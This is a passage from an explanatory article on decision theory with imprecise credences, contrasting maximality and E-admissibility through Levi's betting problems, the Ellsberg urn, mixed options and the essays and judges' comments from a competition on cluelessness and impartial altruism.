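(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) / (half-width of A's range + half-width of B's range).

Suppose A's expected value ranges from −1 to 9 and B's from 0 to 2. The midpoints are 4 and 1, and the half-widths are 5 and 1, so the agent favors A to degree 3/6, or 0.5, whereas maximality does not rank the two options.

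The competition's judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who has worked with DiGiovanni on related questions. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) published Mogensen's and Clifton's comments on Vinding's essay. Mogensen objected that maximality answers the yes-or-no question of whether an agent should prefer A to B, and wanted a clearer account of what a degree of preference means. Clifton thought the boundaries of a real agent's credal set were "hopelessly fuzzy", so in practice the agent could not even say that A is better to some degree. DiGiovanni also commented on the essay, raising a similar worry that the degrees would be too vague to use. Vinding replied that a graded measure would leave far fewer comparisons undecided.

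Clifton also pointed out that the formula violates independence, because adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse its verdict. Vinding gave an example with four probability functions, under which the background is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1.

| Option | Expected value under each function | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 |
| A plus background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 |
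| B plus background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 |

The formula favors A by 0.5 without the background and B by 0.5 with it, although the background doesn't change the difference between the options under any function. Vinding suggests that an agent may reasonably care about the range of total outcomes, and notes that such reversals happen only where maximality gives no ranking. But almost everything in the world is background to a single donation, so a donor could hardly apply the formula without deciding how much of that background to count. Clifton would instead use the midpoint of the differences between the options. That midpoint is zero in both versions of the example, but the method can favor A over B, B over C and C over A.

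### Simulated clueless agents

Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote *The Learning Trap* (2026) for an entrant named Dan, who chose the line of criticism and reproduced the results. The essay uses three models to test how clueless agents fare.

In the first, an agent chooses 500 times among ten interventions and a safe option worth zero. Each intervention's true value comes from a bell curve centered on zero, so about half are harmful, and each use gives a noisy signal of that value. One agent has exact credences. Two others, the "defaulter" and the "free-picker," share a credal set in which an intervention's expected value can initially lie anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. The defaulter uses an intervention only if its lowest expected value is above zero, and the free-picker chooses at random among the options that maximality permits.

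Over 300 runs, the exact agent averaged about 661 and the free-picker about 670, a difference within the noise. The free-picker began with eleven permissible options and ended with one. The defaulter scored zero because it never acted, and so never received the evidence that would have narrowed its credal set. Gamma-maximin, applied one step at a time, would have trapped an agent in the same way.

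The simulation rules out an option if its highest expected value is below a rival's lowest. This test rules out the same options as maximality if the interventions' values can vary independently within the credal set. E-admissibility then permits the same options too, because a single probability function in the set can give one option its highest expected value and all its rivals their lowest. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer maximality to E-admissibility, or the reverse.

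The second model removes the feedback. An agent makes one choice between two actions with equal and opposite values, and the evidence favors neither. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than flipping a coin, and the essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases.

The third model compares policies for choosing between a familiar activity, worth 1 per step, and an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar activity is worth 2 per step with probability p, and otherwise causes a single loss of 50, after which the agent returns to the familiar activity. Over T steps, trying the unfamiliar activity gains T if it turns out well and loses 51 if it does not, because the agent also misses one step of the familiar activity. Trying it has the higher expected value when p is above 51/(T + 51), which is 0.84 for 10 steps and 0.09 for 500. If p ranges from 0.15 to 0.9, trying it over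 500 steps has the higher expected value for every p in that range, so the agent does not need an exact credence.

DiGiovanni made three objections. First, the unawareness argument never supported inaction, so the defaulter does not represent it. Second, one step in the third model reveals everything relevant, whereas learning about some new considerations is much easier than learning about all those that could reverse a verdict. Third, nobody knows how many steps remain. If T could be as low as 100, the threshold rises to 0.34 and exploring no longer dominates. The essay does show that an agent can be clueless about single acts without being clueless about policies, but only where acting brings informative feedback. Nobody will observe most of the effects that worry Mogensen and DiGiovanni.

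### The competition's outcome

The competition drew 76 essays. Besides smaller prizes, the organizers offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution, according to PhilEvents' *CFP*. The judges did not award that prize, and Aldred and Tremlett report that the essays did not significantly change the judges' minds. Because one of the judges wrote the argument, this outcome is limited evidence that it is sound.

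Thornley's essay on mixed options won first place. Vinding's essay shared second place with a pseudonymous defense of "bracketing", which sets aside the consequences an agent is clueless about. In the version the defense favors, the agent considers each affected person separately and counts only those for whom one option is clearly better. DiGiovanni said the defense had moved them toward this version but doubted that it would guide many choices, since a donation to fight malaria seems to help some people in the far future and harm others. *The Learning Trap* did not make the shortlist.

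## An option that is best under no probability

E-admissibility and maximality disagree only about options that no single alternative dominates but that do not have the highest expected value, even tied, under any probability in the set. E-admissibility forbids these options because they are never optimal, while maximality permits them.

### Levi's two problems

Levi illustrates the disagreement with two problems. An agent has no evidence about a hypothesis H, so the probability p of H could be anything from 0 to 1. In the first problem, a bet on H wins $55 if H is true and loses $45 if it is false, a bet against H wins $55 if H is false and loses $45 if it is true, and declining both leaves the agent with $0. The second problem is the same, except that each bet wins $45 or loses $55.

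| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on H | 100p − 45 | 100p − 55 |
| Bet against H | 55 − 100p | 45 − 100p |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Where declining is best | nowhere | p from 0.45 to 0.55 |
| E-admissibility permits | either bet | all three |
| Maximality permits | all three | all three |

If losing a bet counts as 0 and winning it as 1, declining is worth 0.45 in the first problem and 0.55 in the second. The first problem therefore works like the choice among three bets with a sure payment of 0.4, and the second like the same choice with a sure payment of 0.6.

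Maximality again treats the two cases alike, since no option in either problem dominates another. Levi shows that the rule permits exactly those options that come first in some ranking consistent with the preferences all the functions share. In both problems they share none, so every ranking is allowed, including those that put $0 first. In the first problem, however, no probability of H makes $0 the best option.

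Levi argues that just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible, nobody should choose an option that is best under no probability they regard as permissible. A defender of maximality can reply that choosing an option does not mean judging it best. Levi also observes that an agent with one exact but unknown probability can be sure that $0 is not the best choice in the first problem. This is a good reason for such an agent to take one of the bets, but it is less clear that it is a reason for an agent who has no exact probability.

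In his 1980 book *The Enterprise of Knowledge*, Levi allowed maximality in certain special cases. He withdrew this exception after criticism from Seidenfeld, and from then on required every permissible choice to be E-admissible, whatever further tests the agent used.

### Consistency across menus

In Levi's first problem, E-admissibility permits the agent to decline either bet when it is offered alone, but forbids declining both when they are offered together. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, counts this pattern against the rule, using bets that win £10 or lose £5. The pattern violates union consistency, the condition that an option acceptable on each of two menus should be acceptable on the combined menu. Someone who would order steak when the alternative is fish, and also when the alternative is chicken, should be willing to order it when all three are available.

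Mogensen makes the related complaint that an agent who follows E-admissibility cannot justify rejecting $0 in the first problem by naming a better option on the menu. The argument assumes binary independence, the condition that an agent's preference between two options should not depend on what else is available. If the agent rejects $0 because they prefer one of the bets, they should still prefer that bet when it and $0 are the only options, but E-admissibility then permits $0.

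Levi accepts this consequence. An agent can decline a lone bet on H because H may be improbable, and decline a lone bet against H because H may be probable. H cannot be both, so these reasons together don't support declining when both bets are available. On Levi's view, $0 is incomparable with each bet, not worse than either, but the agent still may not choose it. The steak example assumes a diner with a single ranking of the dishes, which Levi's agent lacks. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, also defends violations of the standard consistency conditions, arguing that rational choice without exact probabilities aims at robustness and so depends on which options are available.

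Bradley also argues for maximality by comparing what it excludes with what E-admissibility excludes. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays a tiny bonus whatever happens, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet looks clearly worse, but both rules permit it because the bonus makes it better if the coin can never land heads. Bradley concludes that E-admissibility does not solve this problem and also violates union consistency.

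Bradley treats maximality as only a necessary condition for rational choice, which leaves open whether a further test should exclude more options. One candidate is to minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is the amount by which an option's expected value falls short of the best available. With Bradley's bets and £0, this rule requires £0, because its regret is at most 10 while each bet's regret can reach 15. E-admissibility forbids £0 here. If only one of the bets is available alongside £0, the regret rule requires the bet, because its regret is then at most 5. The regret rule therefore also violates union consistency.

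### The Ellsberg urn

In the 2019 working paper, Mogensen gives another argument for maximality, based on Ellsberg's urn. Many people choose a bet on red over a bet on black, but a bet on black-or-yellow over a bet on red-or-yellow. Since no single probability function supports both choices, Mogensen concludes that E-admissibility rules out the pattern and maximality allows it.

But each decision has only two options, so both rules permit either bet. Mogensen's argument also depends on the premise that an agent without exact probabilities must use the same function for both decisions. Levi rejects this premise.

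One way to supply the premise is to treat the two decisions as a single choice among four plans. Let b be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and suppose each winning bet pays $100.

| Plan | Expected value in dollars |
|---|---|
| Red, and black-or-yellow | 100 |
| Black, and red-or-yellow | 100 |
| Red, and red-or-yellow | 133.33 − 100b |
| Black, and black-or-yellow | 66.67 + 100b |

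All four plans tie at $100 when b is 1/3, so E-admissibility permits the first plan, which is the common pattern. Someone who strictly prefers that pattern should be willing to pay a cent for it. The plan is then worth $99.99 and is nowhere-optimal, so E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality forbids it too, because the second plan dominates it. The two rules would differ only if the second plan were unavailable, so the urn example gives no reason to favor maximality over E-admissibility.

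### Adding a coin

Walley pointed out, using an example like Levi's first problem, that maximality and E-admissibility no longer disagree if the agent can choose mixed options. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets the agent takes, the expected value is $5 for every p. This mixed option dominates the $0 from declining, so maximality now forbids declining, as E-admissibility does. In the second problem, the same coin flip has an expected value of −$5, so both rules still permit declining.

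The second problem also shows that agents should be careful about choosing at random among permissible options. Both bets are E-admissible, but declining both dominates tossing a coin to choose between them.

Schervish and colleagues prove that if the credal set is closed and convex and the agent has finitely many options, then for every nowhere-optimal option, some mixture of the E-admissible options dominates it.

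An imagined game shows why. The agent picks a mixture, an opponent picks a probability function from the credal set, and the agent wins the amount by which the mixture's expected value exceeds that of the nowhere-optimal option. If the opponent picks first, the agent can always win something, because some option beats the nowhere-optimal one under each function. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the agent can guarantee just as much when picking first, provided that both players can average their choices. The agent can do so by mixing options, and the opponent can because the credal set is convex. So one mixture beats the nowhere-optimal option under every function.

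The result can fail if the credal set is not convex. Suppose the set contains only 0.2 and 0.8 as probabilities of X, and the agent can choose a bet that pays 100 if X is true, a bet that pays 100 if X is false, or a sure 60. Under each probability, one of the bets is worth 80, so the sure 60 is nowhere-optimal and E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality permits it even when every mixture is available, because no mixture dominates it. A lottery that picks the first bet with probability w and the second otherwise is worth 80 − 60w if the probability of X is 0.2 and 20 + 60w if it is 0.8. These values add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or less. If the set also contains all the probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, the sure 60 is best at 0.5 and both rules permit it.

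The result can also fail when a convex credal set omits part of its boundary. Schervish and colleagues give an example in which one option would have tied for best on the omitted part. That option is nowhere-optimal, but no mixture has a higher expected value than it under every function in the set. With finitely many options, the result still holds for an open set, which omits its whole boundary.

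Levi replies to Walley that decisions in which every mixture is available are the exception. He argues that otherwise nobody would ever face a choice between just two options, and economists could not infer preferences from such choices. Those consequences do follow, but it seems doubtful that such decisions are the exception, since most people can toss a coin. They may be unable to commit themselves to the result, though, and someone who tosses a coin and then reconsiders has not chosen a mixed option.

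Without that ability, the two rules still disagree about $0. If E-admissibility forbids an option when mixtures are available, it also forbids that option when they are not. Maximality lacks this property, and Bradley sees no reason to require it, because an agent need not care how the available options compare with unavailable ones. The change is sharper under Gamma-maximin, which requires $0 in Levi's first problem without the coin and forbids it with the coin.

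### Thornley's argument

Mixed options are central to the competition's winning essay, Thornley's (2026) *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which disputes DiGiovanni's claim that impartial altruism justifies no preference between actions. Thornley imagines an agent so clueless about a proposition X that their credal set contains one probability for X below 1% and another above 99%. The agent can choose an action that saves 100 lives if X is true, one that saves 100 lives if X is false, or one that saves one life for certain.

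Saving one life is nowhere-optimal, since under every probability function at least one of the two bets saves at least 50 lives in expectation. Thornley thinks choosing to save one life is wrong when the options differ only in their consequences, and infers that the agent must be justified in preferring at least one of the bets. DiGiovanni's first premise does not allow this preference, because each bet is worse than saving one life under some probability function. A follower of Levi could agree that the choice is wrong without accepting Thornley's inference, since E-admissibility can forbid an option without ranking it below any particular alternative.

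Thornley's second argument avoids this reply by adding a fair coin. Flipping the coin to choose between the bets saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X, so this mixed option dominates saving one life. If dominance justifies a preference, and Thornley thinks DiGiovanni would agree that it does, the agent is justified in preferring the coin flip. Given a closed, convex credal set and finitely many options, the same reasoning applies to every option that is best under no probability in the set. A single real example of such an option would then refute DiGiovanni's conclusion.

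Thornley's example is a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The donor could also give $4.99 or $5.01. To judge $5 better than both, the donor would need to believe in something like a threshold at exactly $5, and they could hardly reach that belief just by reflecting on their present evidence. Thornley calls this comparison the flanking variants test and concludes from it that the donation is nowhere-optimal.

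The mixture that dominates such a donation might involve a huge number of actions, and the donor might be unable to find it. Thornley therefore recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one function. No alternative can dominate that option, because every other pure option is worse under that function. Every mixture is worse too, since its value is an average that includes at least one worse option.

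To find such an option, the agent can use the probabilities they would give if forced to name numbers. If several options tie, the agent can change a probability slightly, for example from 80% to 79.999%, until one option is best. Thornley remarks that this brings clueless agents almost back to maximizing expected value with a single probability function. After a commenter objected that these agents could still use different functions for different decisions, Thornley conceded that "almost" might be too strong. Pettigrew and colleagues' result on planning for many possible decisions would limit that freedom.

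### Objections to the mixed-options argument

A participant in the forum discussion found a flaw in the flanking variants test. The test shows at most that $5 is not better than both $4.99 and $5.01, but a nowhere-optimal option must be strictly worse than some alternative under every function. If a cent makes no difference, the three donations could tie for best. Thornley accepted the objection and gave an example of why ties matter. When the options are saving 50 lives for certain and the two bets on saving 100, the certain option is never uniquely best. However, it ties for best when X has a probability of one half, and no mixture of the bets dominates it.

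Ties are easy to produce with a convex credal set. Suppose the donor chooses only how much to give to Make-A-Wish, and each dollar given does v more good than a dollar kept, where v ranges from −1 to 1. When v is zero, every donation ties for best, including $5. To show that $5 is nowhere-optimal, one would need to show that some other use of the money does better whenever v is zero. Thornley now proposes asking whether ideal reflection could lead the donor to judge the donation at least jointly best among everything they could do. Thornley still thinks the answer is no for the $5 donation, but admits this is much harder to check. The theorem about mixtures still holds without the simpler test, but Thornley has not established that the donation is an example of it.

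Before this concession, Jim Buhler, another forum participant, had asked why the test would not rule out every donation to every charity. Thornley replied that if there are finitely many options, at least one must be best under each function, and that the easiest of these to identify are extreme options, such as giving away all one's money, because the donor cannot give more. But a donor can give everything a millisecond earlier or later, and Thornley agreed that the test might then exclude even this option. Thornley considered choosing an option excluded in this way a more forgivable mistake than choosing one that is nowhere-optimal on a coarser description of the choices.

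Another commenter doubted that a mixture the agent has not thought of can make an option impermissible. Thornley replied with a case in which someone choosing between A and B remembers once discovering a third option that dominated B but not A, but can no longer remember what it was. Choosing B seems wrong. The commenter shared this intuition but remained unsure whether a decision rule should depend on options the agent cannot choose.

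Clifton raised a problem with this preference for the coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the agent has a bet that saves 100 lives if X is true, which they do not prefer to saving one life for certain. The same is true if it lands tails. The agent therefore prefers the coin flip to saving one life while knowing that they will not prefer the resulting bet, whichever way the coin lands. Clifton thinks no rule should require such a preference, but had no alternative to dominance.

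Thornley answered that fairness can sometimes justify preferring a lottery to each of its possible results, as when a coin decides which of two people receives a benefit. This doesn't help much with the bets on X, which don't involve fairness. Thornley also noted that the recommended rule never requires a mixed option, because a mixed option is never uniquely best. But Thornley pointed out that dominance has a stranger consequence. In the example with 100 lives, a lottery with a 97% chance of saving nobody and a 1.5% chance of each bet saves 1.5 lives in expectation under every probability function, so it dominates saving one life for certain.

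One proposed repair is to enlarge the credal set until the agent's present expectations match those they will have after the toss. The larger set would include functions under which X is almost certainly false if the coin lands heads and almost certainly true if it lands tails. Under such a function the coin flip saves almost nobody, so it no longer dominates the single life. Thornley objected that no amount of reflection would lead the agent to believe in this connection between X and the coin. A commenter suggested treating the added functions as describing how the agent chooses rather than what the agent believes.

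Donors can sometimes avoid the problem by dividing their money. In the made-up three-charity example, giving half to bed nets and half to family planning is worth 2.5 under every function, compared with 1 for Make-A-Wish, if benefits are proportional to the amount given. The donor makes both gifts at once, so there is no later result to reconsider. Thornley cites Michael St. Jules, who similarly showed that a portfolio of interventions can be better than doing nothing on every worldview considered, even if no single intervention is.

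Clifton's main reservation, which Aldred and Tremlett published with the results, was that being uniquely best under one function is a "very thin form of support". Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one function but terrible under another that favors leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development. Clifton would not let such weak support override other plausible moral views, so if common-sense morality strongly favors an option that is best under no function, choosing it should at least be permissible.

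Thornley agreed that choosing such an option could be permissible all things considered. Refusing to push someone in front of a trolley to save five people is wrong on purely impartial grounds, but moral uncertainty can still make the refusal permissible. When several options are each uniquely best under some probability function and no other moral consideration separates them, Thornley's rule lets the agent choose any of them. Thornley would personally use the probabilities they would give if forced to name numbers.
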